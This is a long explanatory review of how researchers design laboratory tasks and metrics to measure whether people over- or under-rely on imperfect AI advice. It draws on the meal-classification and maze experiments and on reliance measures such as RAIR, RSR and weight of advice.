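# Designing laboratory tasks to study reliance on imperfect AI advice

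## Reliance on AI advice, and when a task can measure it

Reliance on AI advice means letting a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system determine one's own answer or decision. For example, a physician might adopt a diagnosis the system suggests, or a programmer might accept code it proposes. Because these systems make mistakes, people can err either by accepting advice that is wrong, called overreliance, or by rejecting advice that is right when their own answer is wrong, called underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and one's own judgment when the advice is wrong.

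Engineers worried about both failures long before chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to a 1997 typology of automation, which called them "misuse" and "disuse". Its modern examples include lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

Researchers seldom get to watch people make real decisions with AI advice. Even when they do, they can call an answer overreliance only if they know the advice was wrong, and outside the laboratory the correct answer often becomes known late or never. It would also be unethical to insert false diagnoses into real patients' care to see which physicians notice. Researchers therefore build proxy tasks, which are laboratory tasks that stand in for real decisions made with AI help. These tasks have known answers, and the experimenter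 can count the errors in the advice or plant them.

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 papers, in which participants did tasks as varied as predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, choosing medicines for fictional aliens and estimating the number of jellybeans in a picture. Invented tasks suit lay participants and let the experimenter control confounding factors, though the results may not carry over to real applications. Most of the tasks came from high-stakes fields such as criminal justice, medicine and finance, but experts seldom took part. Researchers often chose tasks based on the data available. Many studied rearrest because datasets on defendants were popular and easy to get, while few studied hiring, where the public debate about AI was also lively, because data were lacking.

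### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust and reliance are different, though much of this literature treats them as the same thing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish them, following a 2004 review of trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is observable behavior. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice.

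Trust in an adviser does not fully determine whether people follow the advice. A bank customer may accept a proposal from an adviser they distrust because it seems the best on offer, or reject a particular tip they think is wrong from an adviser they generally trust. Time pressure, workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether people follow advice, whatever they think of its source.

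*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour, which is too little for a questionnaire to replace a behavioural measure.

### Something to gain and something to lose

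Some tasks in which people receive AI advice cannot show whether they trust it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as accepting vulnerability to what another agent does. Trust therefore requires risk, which means the person must see an undesirable outcome as possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score takes such a risk, because the score may be wrong and the applicant may default. A participant who already knows the answer does not depend on the AI and faces no bad outcome if it is wrong, so asking them "do you trust the system?" does not measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues thought that many machine-learning datasets put people in this position.

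They illustrated the point with ERASER, a collection of language datasets for testing whether AI systems can give reasons for their answers. They placed each dataset on a chart with two thresholds. The "effort boundary" separates tasks that people can do quickly from tasks laborious enough that they would welcome help. They used the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words) as a rough measure of effort, and set the boundary at around 774 tokens, which takes a few minutes to read. The "vulnerability boundary" separates tasks where a wrong answer could have undesirable consequences from tasks that exist only to test a model's grasp of language.

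| Dataset | What the person has to decide | Average tokens | Undesirable event possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | No |
| CoS-E | The answer to a common-sense question | 28 | No |
| MultiRC | Answers about a short passage | 303 | No |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports a claim | 327 | Yes |
| MovieReviews | Whether a review is favourable | 774 | Yes |
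| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about an article | 3,583 | Yes |
| Evidence Inference | What a clinical trial found about a treatment | 4,761 | Yes |

By their count, only "two to three" of the datasets passed both tests. They probably gave a range because MovieReviews is borderline on the effort test. Evidence Inference passes most clearly, because reading a trial report takes real effort and a misreading could harm a patient.

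The chart works better as an illustration than as a way to sort tasks, because length is a poor guide to effort. Short items can also be hard. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used logical reasoning questions of a couple of hundred words, far below 774 tokens, and its trial runs suggested that participants would need at least a minute for each.

A more serious difficulty is that the risk recorded in the chart may not fall on the participant. A misread trial report endangers patients, but it does not harm a paid online worker who spends an hour answering questions about it. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as requiring the AI's user to perceive a risk to their own interests, and they advise experimenters to verify this before claiming to measure trust. A dataset can therefore pass both boundaries even when the participant has nothing at stake. The same is true of the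 many studies in criminal justice and medicine that Lai and colleagues counted, because a serious subject does not by itself give the participant anything to lose. Experimenters have to create that risk with money, a staged danger or deception about what is at stake.

Jacovi and colleagues made an exception for high stakes, which they wrote may call for trust even when a task is easy. This seems to contradict the argument about people who already know the answer, but high stakes only increase a need for help that already exists. Suppose a pharmacist reads labels correctly 99 times in 100, and each misreading costs $10,000. Working alone, the pharmacist loses an average of $100 per label. Following a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 would cut the average loss to $10, so the pharmacist has a good reason to depend on the system, and something to lose when it fails, even though the task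 is easy. If the pharmacist never misread a label and reading took no effort, the system would offer no benefit, however expensive a mistake might be.

The two conditions are therefore more useful as matters of degree than as cutoffs. One is the need for help, which is how much accuracy a participant gains, or effort they save, by using the AI instead of working alone. The other is how much the participant actually loses by following wrong advice. He et al. turned these into a rule for building proxy tasks: participants should find a need to rely on the AI, because the task is hard or the benefit is visible, and should take some risk in doing so.

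In their survey, Lai and colleagues distinguish "emulation" tasks, in which an AI imitates something people already do well, such as recognising a horse in a photograph, from "discovery" tasks, in which the truth depends on processes outside human judgment, such as whether a borrower will repay. People gain little from help with emulation tasks, so most researchers have chosen discovery tasks. But these can be so hard that participants cannot tell good advice from bad. In some studies that asked people to identify deceptive hotel reviews, those working alone did little better than guessing.

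### How researchers count reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all answers

A high value may only mean that the advice was good. To isolate overreliance, researchers restrict the count to wrong advice:

agreement with wrong advice = final answers that match wrong advice / items with wrong advice

The corresponding figure for underreliance is the share of items with correct advice on which the final answer is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it matters to measure overreliance and underreliance separately. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance, so the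 overall gain is not evidence that explanations helped people spot errors.

Even the restricted measure has a flaw, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a participant answers 200 two-option questions. Their solo accuracy, the share they get right without AI, is 0.55. The AI's accuracy is 0.70, and its errors are independent of the participant's. On average, the questions divide as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
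|---|---|---|
| Participant right alone | 77 | 33 |
| Participant wrong alone | 63 | 27 |

If this participant ignores the AI completely, they will still give the same wrong answer as the AI on 27 of the 60 questions where it errs, because each question has only two options. Their agreement with wrong advice is then 45 percent, even though they never relied on the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues avoid the problem with a two-stage procedure from older research on human advisers, in which participants answer alone, see the advice, then answer again. Four outcomes remain after they exclude the questions where the first answer matches the advice, since nobody can tell from those whether participants relied on the AI or on themselves.

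| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of useful corrections that the participant accepted:

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

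Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of harmful suggestions that the participant resisted:

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Someone who always follows the AI has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Someone who never follows it has an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, and someone who follows it only when it is right has 1 on both. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes the same ratios as sums over items. Its denominator for RAIR includes every case where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, whatever the participant finally chose. This matters when a question has more than two options, because a participant can then switch from one wrong answer to another.

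Researchers need both RAIR and RSR because an intervention can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw similar examples as explanations had a higher RAIR than those whose explanations pointed to features of the case, meaning they accepted good corrections more often. They also had a lower RSR than participants who got no explanation, meaning they accepted bad corrections more often. The estimated drop in RSR was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent, which is too wide a range to show its size precisely.

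Two-stage answering requires many questions because only some of them count toward either ratio. In the invented example, only 96 of the 200 questions do, and only 33 of those count toward RSR. In a study by He and colleagues, each participant answered two batches of six questions, and the AI was wrong on two in each batch, so no participant could contribute more than four answers to RSR.

Two-stage answering may also change the behaviour it measures. A person who has committed to an answer has already thought about the question, and He and colleagues list this step among the interventions that an earlier team used to reduce overreliance. Many real systems show their suggestion immediately, so overreliance could well be lower in a two-stage task than with those systems.

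A coarser measure from the same procedure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the AI's answer. It ignores whether the change was wise. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A participant who first guesses 100, sees the advice 160 and settles on 130 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means full adoption. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. Because the formula uses absolute distances, it also gives 0.5 to someone who moves from 100 to 70, away from the advice, so a careful analyst checks the direction. Like the switch fraction, the weight measures how much the advice influenced the participant but doesn't show whether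 the participant was right to follow it.

All these measures assume that the advice is a single answer, which the person either accepts or rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit this assumption, because a reply can be partly right, a user can accept the argument but reject the recommendation, and influence can build up over many turns. They propose other methods for such uses, including comparing a user's draft with the final text and running controlled studies with errors planted by the experimenter. A proxy task with one right answer per question is less like a conversation, but it produces a count that everyone can interpret.

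### Three views of appropriate reliance, mostly tested on novices

Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and sorted them into three views.

Ten studies take the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Another 10 take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which uses a first answer and the two ratios. The remaining two take the dominance view, which concerns how far the technology sways people for better or worse and has a name for each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

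The three views classify the same behaviour differently. When a participant is wrong alone, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the case counts as overreliance under the traditional view, is excluded under the appropriateness view, and is "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view. When a participant drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, the case is appropriate reliance under the first two views but "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. Two papers may therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour, so readers have to check how each paper calculates the rate before comparing them.

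The experiments are more alike than their measures. Novices or online crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies, and 20 used two-stage answering, some alongside advice shown from the start. Seven simulated the AI rather than using a real one, often so that the experimenter could set its accuracy and choose exactly where it made errors. But people learn to recognise a real system's typical mistakes, and simulated mistakes may not follow the same pattern. In about half of the studies, the researchers acknowledged that lay participants or unfamiliar tasks limited what they could conclude. The best-measured behaviour in the field is how non-experts revise answers to unfamiliar questions, usually after committing to an answer of their own.

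### What careful judgment is worth to a participant

Whether those non-experts had a reason to think hard about the advice depends on how they were paid. The invented participant from above, whose solo accuracy is 0.55 and whose AI has an accuracy of 0.70, can illustrate this. The calculation does not come from any of the studies.

Both are right on 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385 of the questions. On 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315 only the AI is right, and on 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165 only the participant is. If the participant keeps every answer that the AI confirms, then

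final accuracy = 0.385 + 0.315 × RAIR + 0.165 × RSR

The table applies this to four ways of treating the advice, with a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer.

| Strategy | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Earned per item at 1 cent | Earned per item at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 cents | 27.5 cents |
| Always follow it | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 cents | 35 cents |
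| Choose perfectly between the two | 1 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.865 cents | 43.25 cents |
| Choose with mistakes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.688 cents | 34.4 cents |

Choosing perfectly when to follow the advice yields 0.165 more correct answers per item than always following it. That gain is worth 0.165 cents per item with a 1-cent bonus and 8.25 cents with a 50-cent bonus. If weighing the advice takes an extra 30 seconds per item, the participant earns about 20 cents an hour for that extra time with the small bonus and $9.90 an hour with the large one. With the 1-cent bonus, someone who accepts all the advice has made a sensible decision about their time, but their RSR will be zero.

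Real bonuses can be close to the lower figure. In a pilot study, He and colleagues paid participants £7.50 an hour plus £0.05 for each correct decision. At the accuracies assumed here, an extra half-minute of thought per question would earn at most £0.99 an hour.

The participant in the last row of the table resists half of the harmful suggestions and accepts 70 percent of the useful ones, yet scores slightly below someone who accepts every suggestion. This happens because the AI is more accurate than the participant, so its useful suggestions outnumber its harmful ones by nearly two to one. Schemmer and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an AI's errors have no pattern that a person could detect. The best policy is then to follow the AI always if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate.

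The figure of 0.165 also depends on the participant's and the AI's errors being independent, but people and machines often get the same hard questions wrong. If the participant, working alone, correctly answered only a third of the questions that the AI gets wrong, the advantage of perfect choice over blind following would shrink to 0.10 per item. If an experimenter instead plants every error on a question that participants answer correctly by themselves, the advantage rises to 0.30 per item, or 15 cents at the larger bonus. Participants then have good reason to stay alert, but the errors are unusually easy to catch.

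## Judging the fat content of meals: when a stand-in question misleads

A bonus for correct answers can reward careful judgment only if the task requires judgment. Many studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs, don't require it. They use a prediction task, in which people read the AI's explanation and guess what the AI will answer. If people guess well, the researchers conclude that the explanation works.

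In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether results from prediction tasks, which they call "proxy tasks", carry over to people making their own decisions. They ran a prediction task and a decision task with the same photographs of meals. People trusted one kind of explanation more in the prediction task and the other kind more in the decision task.

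### Two questions about the same plates

In the prediction task, participants saw 24 plates of food and the true fat content of each. A simulated AI had to decide whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. Participants read its explanation and answered the question "What will the AI decide?" The researchers provided the true fat content to test people's understanding of the AI, not their knowledge of nutrition.

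Participants saw two kinds of explanation. An "inductive" explanation showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar, and participants had to work out what the resemblance implied. A "deductive" explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone saw 12 plates with each kind, so each participant served as their own comparison. The order varied from person to person.

The AI was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers designed its six errors as recognition errors, such as mistaking the apples and beets on one plate for avocados and bacon. They placed the errors at fixed positions, three in each half. They recruited 200 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept 183 after dropping those who failed questions such as "What color is the sky?" The task took seven minutes on average and paid $2.

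In the decision task, participants judged for themselves whether each plate reached the fat threshold. Of the 102 people whose answers the researchers kept, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, again with 12 plates for each kind of explanation. Another 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI. This task took ten minutes on average and paid $5.

| | Example plates (inductive) | Ingredient lists (deductive) |
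|---|---|---|
| **Prediction task** | | |
| Correct predictions, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
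| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

Prediction accuracy was about equal with both kinds of explanation, and so was overall accuracy in the decision task. But when the AI was wrong, example plates helped people considerably in the decision task.

Trust and preference were the measures that reversed between the two tasks. Ratings from the prediction task favored example plates, which happened to be the better choice for catching errors. Ratings from the decision task favored ingredient lists, although people accepted more of the wrong advice with them. In this case, then, the opinions of people doing the more realistic task were the worse guide for a designer. Prediction accuracy, supposedly the objective measure, showed no difference between the two kinds.

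The differences in average trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two tasks differed in more than the question. The decision task paid about $30 an hour, compared with $17 for the stand-in task. Its explanations also stated the AI's recommendation, and its participants rated their trust every four plates instead of once per half. The lack of a decision in the stand-in task is the most plausible cause of the reversal, though the experiments did not isolate it.

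### Why the question might matter

The explanation Buçinca and colleagues propose is that thinking takes effort and people avoid it when they can. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation. Someone with a decision to make can glance at the recommendation and move on. (Later work with mazes treats this as a weighing of costs against benefits.)

The effort ratings fit this account. In the prediction task, 61 percent of participants said the ingredient lists required more thinking, so people who had to study the explanations may have favoured the easier kind. In the decision task, people who found the lists demanding could accept the recommendation, and some may have taken the difficulty as a sign that the AI was competent.

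This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not measure how much attention participants paid to the explanations. The prediction task may also have required less attention than they suppose. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right on 75 percent of plates, so a person who ignored every explanation and always gave the true answer would have predicted 75 percent of the AI's decisions correctly. Participants predicted only 64 percent correctly. In the decision task, people who saw explanations were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who saw only recommendations, so at least some must have read the explanations.

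The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the example plates, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. Their opinions resembled those from the prediction task, even though they were making decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people attend to them. If they are right, asking people to think aloud, a standard method for studying reasoning, also changes their reasoning.

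Eleven people are too few to establish this. If nobody had a preference, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23 percent of the time. Graduate students may also have different tastes from online workers. The comments are more useful for showing how people did the task. One participant with example plates first judged that a cake was fatty and then used the AI to confirm it, while another, given a list, went through the ingredients before reaching any view. Many said that errors were easier to spot with example plates, but they also agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw those plates, the opposite of the main experiment's result.

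### Much to gain in accuracy, nothing to lose in money

Participants did need help with the decision task. Those without the AI were right on 46 percent of the plates, no better than flipping a coin, while those who received recommendations were right on 72 percent. But this also means that participants had little knowledge with which to challenge the advice. They could catch the planted errors mainly because the errors were visible. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a participant could see that the example plates showed the wrong food without knowing how much fat either contains.

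The yes-or-no format also allowed participants to match wrong advice without relying on it. Participants shown ingredient lists gave the AI's wrong answer on 52 percent of the plates where it erred, but people with no AI were wrong on 54 percent of plates. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is still valid, since the same baseline applies to both.

Participants faced no consequences for mistakes. They received a flat payment regardless of accuracy and did not have to eat the meals. Someone who skipped every explanation earned as much as someone who studied them all, in less time. People deciding about their own diet, or a patient's, might skip explanations less often.

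Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, fixed the question format but barely raised the stakes. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it with one that was lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Each step offered about ten options, so participants were unlikely to choose the AI's wrong answer by chance. Wrong advice clearly reduced accuracy. On meals where the simulated AI erred, people working alone identified the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The researchers offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each of three batches, or about 3.5 cents per person recruited.

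### Trusting an AI and deciding well with it

The same experiment tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Together these groups found the right ingredient on 27 percent of the meals where the AI erred, up from 8 percent. Participants who trusted and liked the AI more did worse on those meals. But the difference in average trust between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

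Preferences were also a poor guide to performance in another decision task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared example-based explanations with ones that showed how much each feature of a case had counted. Of the 26 participants, 11 preferred the feature explanations, but seven of those 11 made better decisions with examples.

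Trust is still related to behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, participants who reported more trust were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. A trust rating can thus help predict how often a person will follow advice but be of little use in predicting whether they will follow it at the right moments. Raees and Papangelis reach a similar view in their review, in which 20 of the 22 experiments collected self-reports alongside behaviour.

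### Looking for the same gap in other tasks

Other teams have compared predicting an AI with deciding alongside it, though not with the meal tasks, and their results only partly agree.

The closest parallel is an older study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which put both questions to the same people and so ruled out differences between groups of participants. For each of 12 New York apartments, participants guessed what price a statistical model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. Some saw the model's formula and others did not, and the model appeared to use either two features or eight. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's prediction, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its formula hidden.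 For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, where the model's price was far too high, people who could see a formula corrected that price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, showed the same pattern.

So an explanation can make an AI easier to predict without helping people decide. But the design may have drawn more attention to the model than an ordinary decision would, because everyone had to guess the model's answer before giving their own.

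Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found no reversal. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had diabetes and received a system's advice on insulin doses, along with rules, examples or no explanation. In one experiment, 45 people predicted the system's advice, and neither rules nor examples significantly changed their accuracy. In another, 45 different people chose the dose themselves. Again, neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, although both made people follow the advice more often. A designer would have drawn the same conclusion about accuracy from either task, but with about 15 people per group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

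The evidence supports using prediction tasks cautiously. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls for stand-in tasks with a verified connection to real ones. Prediction is still a reasonable measure of understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses it this way, hiding the AI's answer on 20 test items so that participants have to infer it from the explanation. But people who understand an AI in this sense won't necessarily know when to reject its advice.

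Even a task that gives participants a real decision can be uninformative. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts review real online purchases. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, Jesus and colleagues had found that a model's fraud score lowered accuracy and that adding explanations recovered much of the loss. Half the purchases in that experiment's sample were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally.

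Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the true fraud rate of 15 percent, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and weighted each mistake by its estimated cost to the merchant. This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6 to 82.2 percent. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy or save more money, and it slowed the analysts down. Yet the analysts were sure of 36 percent of their decisions with the most reassuring kind of explanation, compared with 24 percent with the score alone. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order. But although both experiments had experts make their usual kind of decision on real cases, they produced opposite results on whether explanations help.

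## Finding the exit of a maze: difficulty, checking and pay

By the early 2020s, many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers attributed this to fixed habits of mind. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that people choose, perhaps without noticing, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. They argued that most earlier explanations had taken about as much effort to check as the task took to do. In the meal experiments, for example, adding up the nutrients in a list of ingredients is hardly easier than judging the photograph. To test their account, the researchers needed a task whose difficulty they could set, so they chose mazes and ran five studies with 731 participants in total.

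### Five requirements for a task

Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted a question with more than two possible answers. It had to be hard enough that it "presupposes the need for an AI's help", but it could not require specialist knowledge. They also needed to be able to vary its difficulty and explain the AI's answer in more than one way.

As with the yes-or-no questions about meals, people can match a wrong suggestion by accident, but with four exits, random guessing does so a quarter of the time instead of half. The rate also falls for people who work out their own answers. In a yes-or-no task, someone who ignores the AI and gets 83.5 percent of items right would match its wrong answers 16.5 percent of the time. With four exits, they would match them 5.5 percent of the time if their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong exits.

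The researchers had already found difficulty hard to control. They had first planned two studies with questions about Wikipedia articles, using one paragraph of text for the easy version and five for the hard one, but they saw no large effect and stopped early. In the hard version without explanations, at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. Five paragraphs took little more work than one, which is further evidence that text length is a poor measure of effort.

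A maze gets harder as it gets bigger, and people can't skim it for key words. Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, only one of them correct. A program generated easy mazes of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones of 25 by 25 and hard ones of 50 by 50. Six online workers tried them without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one failed.

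The maze task sacrificed ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour in a task resembles behaviour in the real setting it stands for, because few people solve mazes with an AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the suggested exit to a chess program's recommended move, and the path to the moves the program expects to follow. The comparison is loose, because a chess player can seldom verify a recommended move as conclusively as a path through a maze.

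### An AI that saved effort

The researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 80 percent, close to the 83.5 percent of mazes that people had solved alone in pilot studies. They kept the two figures close so that nobody could do much better by always following the AI or always ignoring it. The AI therefore helped people by saving them effort rather than by raising their accuracy.

This is true on average, but perhaps not for every size of maze, because the 83.5 percent covers all three sizes. If the pilot studies weighted the sizes equally and nearly everyone solved the easy mazes, accuracy on the other two would have averaged about 75 percent. The AI may then have been slightly more accurate than people on the hard mazes, which would give them a second reason to follow it.

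Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on one practice maze in five. In the main part of the experiment, the researchers withheld this feedback to keep trust constant, because people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it fail. For the same reason, they gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and never stated its accuracy. People who did easy and medium mazes saw 30, with six wrong suggestions, and people who did hard mazes saw 15, with three wrong.

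Participants in the first three studies received $4 for about 20 minutes, regardless of how many mazes they got right. Following a wrong suggestion did not reduce their pay, and they did not find out when they had followed one.

### Costs and benefits of checking

The cost-benefit framework, which comes from behavioural economics, describes two strategies. People can rely on the AI, which takes no effort but fails whenever the AI does, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the AI's suggestion. Each strategy has benefits, such as a bonus or the satisfaction of being right, and drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes. People adopt the one with the higher "subjective utility", which is its value as they perceive it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes engaging with the task much less demanding.

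Vasconcelos and colleagues did not express this as an equation, but Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derived one for the choice between accepting advice and solving alone. A person who cares only about the expected payoff accepts the advice when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

Here P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that each is right, λ is the effort of solving the problem, measured in money, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a person is right 90 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, and the person would pay 2 cents to avoid the effort of solving the problem. With a reward of 10 cents and no penalty, the threshold for accepting the AI's advice is 0.90 − 2/10 = 0.70. The AI's accuracy is above this, so the person does best to accept its advice, even though they are more accurate. With a reward of 50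 cents, the threshold rises to 0.86, and they should solve the problem themselves.

The equation leaves out checking, and the framework groups checking a suggestion with solving the maze alone. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats them as separate actions. This suits the mazes better, because an explanation can make a wrong suggestion easy to spot without making the maze easier to solve.

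### Harder mazes and highlighted paths

In Study 1, 340 people saw either the suggested exit alone or the exit with a highlighted path leading to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Half the participants did easy and medium mazes, and the other half did only hard ones.

The 2023 paper reports its results as coefficients such as 1.74, which are not percentages. They are differences in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The earlier workshop paper by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, contains enough detail to convert some of the results. For hard mazes without an explanation, it puts the log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion at 0.686:

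odds = e^0.686 = 1.99

probability = 1.99 / (1 + 1.99) = 0.67

A highlighted path lowers the log-odds by 1.679, to about −0.99, and the same steps give a probability of 0.27.

| Mazes | Wrong suggestions accepted, no explanation | Wrong suggestions accepted, highlighted path | Difference in log-odds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 20% | 9% | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
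| Hard | 67% | 27% | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The percentages describe a typical participant on a typical maze, and averages over all participants would be somewhat closer to 50 percent. The last two columns come from the 2023 paper, which used a different statistical method, so they do not match the percentages exactly.

Highlighted paths clearly helped with hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, they also raised the share of hard mazes that people got right. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the paths would reduce overreliance with medium mazes, but they found no reduction that they could distinguish from chance. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. But the interval runs from a slight increase in overreliance to a large decrease, so the study may have had too few participants to detect a real effect.

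The result for easy mazes also supports the framework less than it seems to. The researchers predicted that highlights would make no difference in easy mazes because they save little effort there. But people accepted almost no wrong suggestions in these mazes even without highlights, so there was little room to reduce errors. The researchers also did not directly test whether highlights helped more in hard mazes than in medium ones. They analysed the hard mazes separately, and the intervals for hard and medium mazes overlap considerably.

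The steep rise in the second column is better evidence that effort matters. Without an explanation, people could check a suggestion only by solving the maze, and they accepted far more wrong suggestions as the mazes got larger. Some of this rise may come from people having less confidence in their own answers rather than from reluctance to do the work.

Study 2 changed the explanation and kept the mazes the same. Another 170 people read the AI's path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), one word per step. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with written directions as with highlights, in both medium and hard mazes. In hard mazes, that corresponds to a rise in acceptance from 27 percent to about 65 percent, almost the same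 as with no explanation. The highlight group came from Study 1, so the comparison was not randomised, but differences between the two groups of participants are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

So the same explanation can work or fail depending on how much effort or time it takes to check the advice. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. Only five clearly showed people with explanations outperforming both the AI and people working alone, and in all five, including the maze study, the explanation made the answer checkable. They call the maze example "unusual" because the explanations in most studies list the features that influenced a prediction, which does not show whether the prediction is right.

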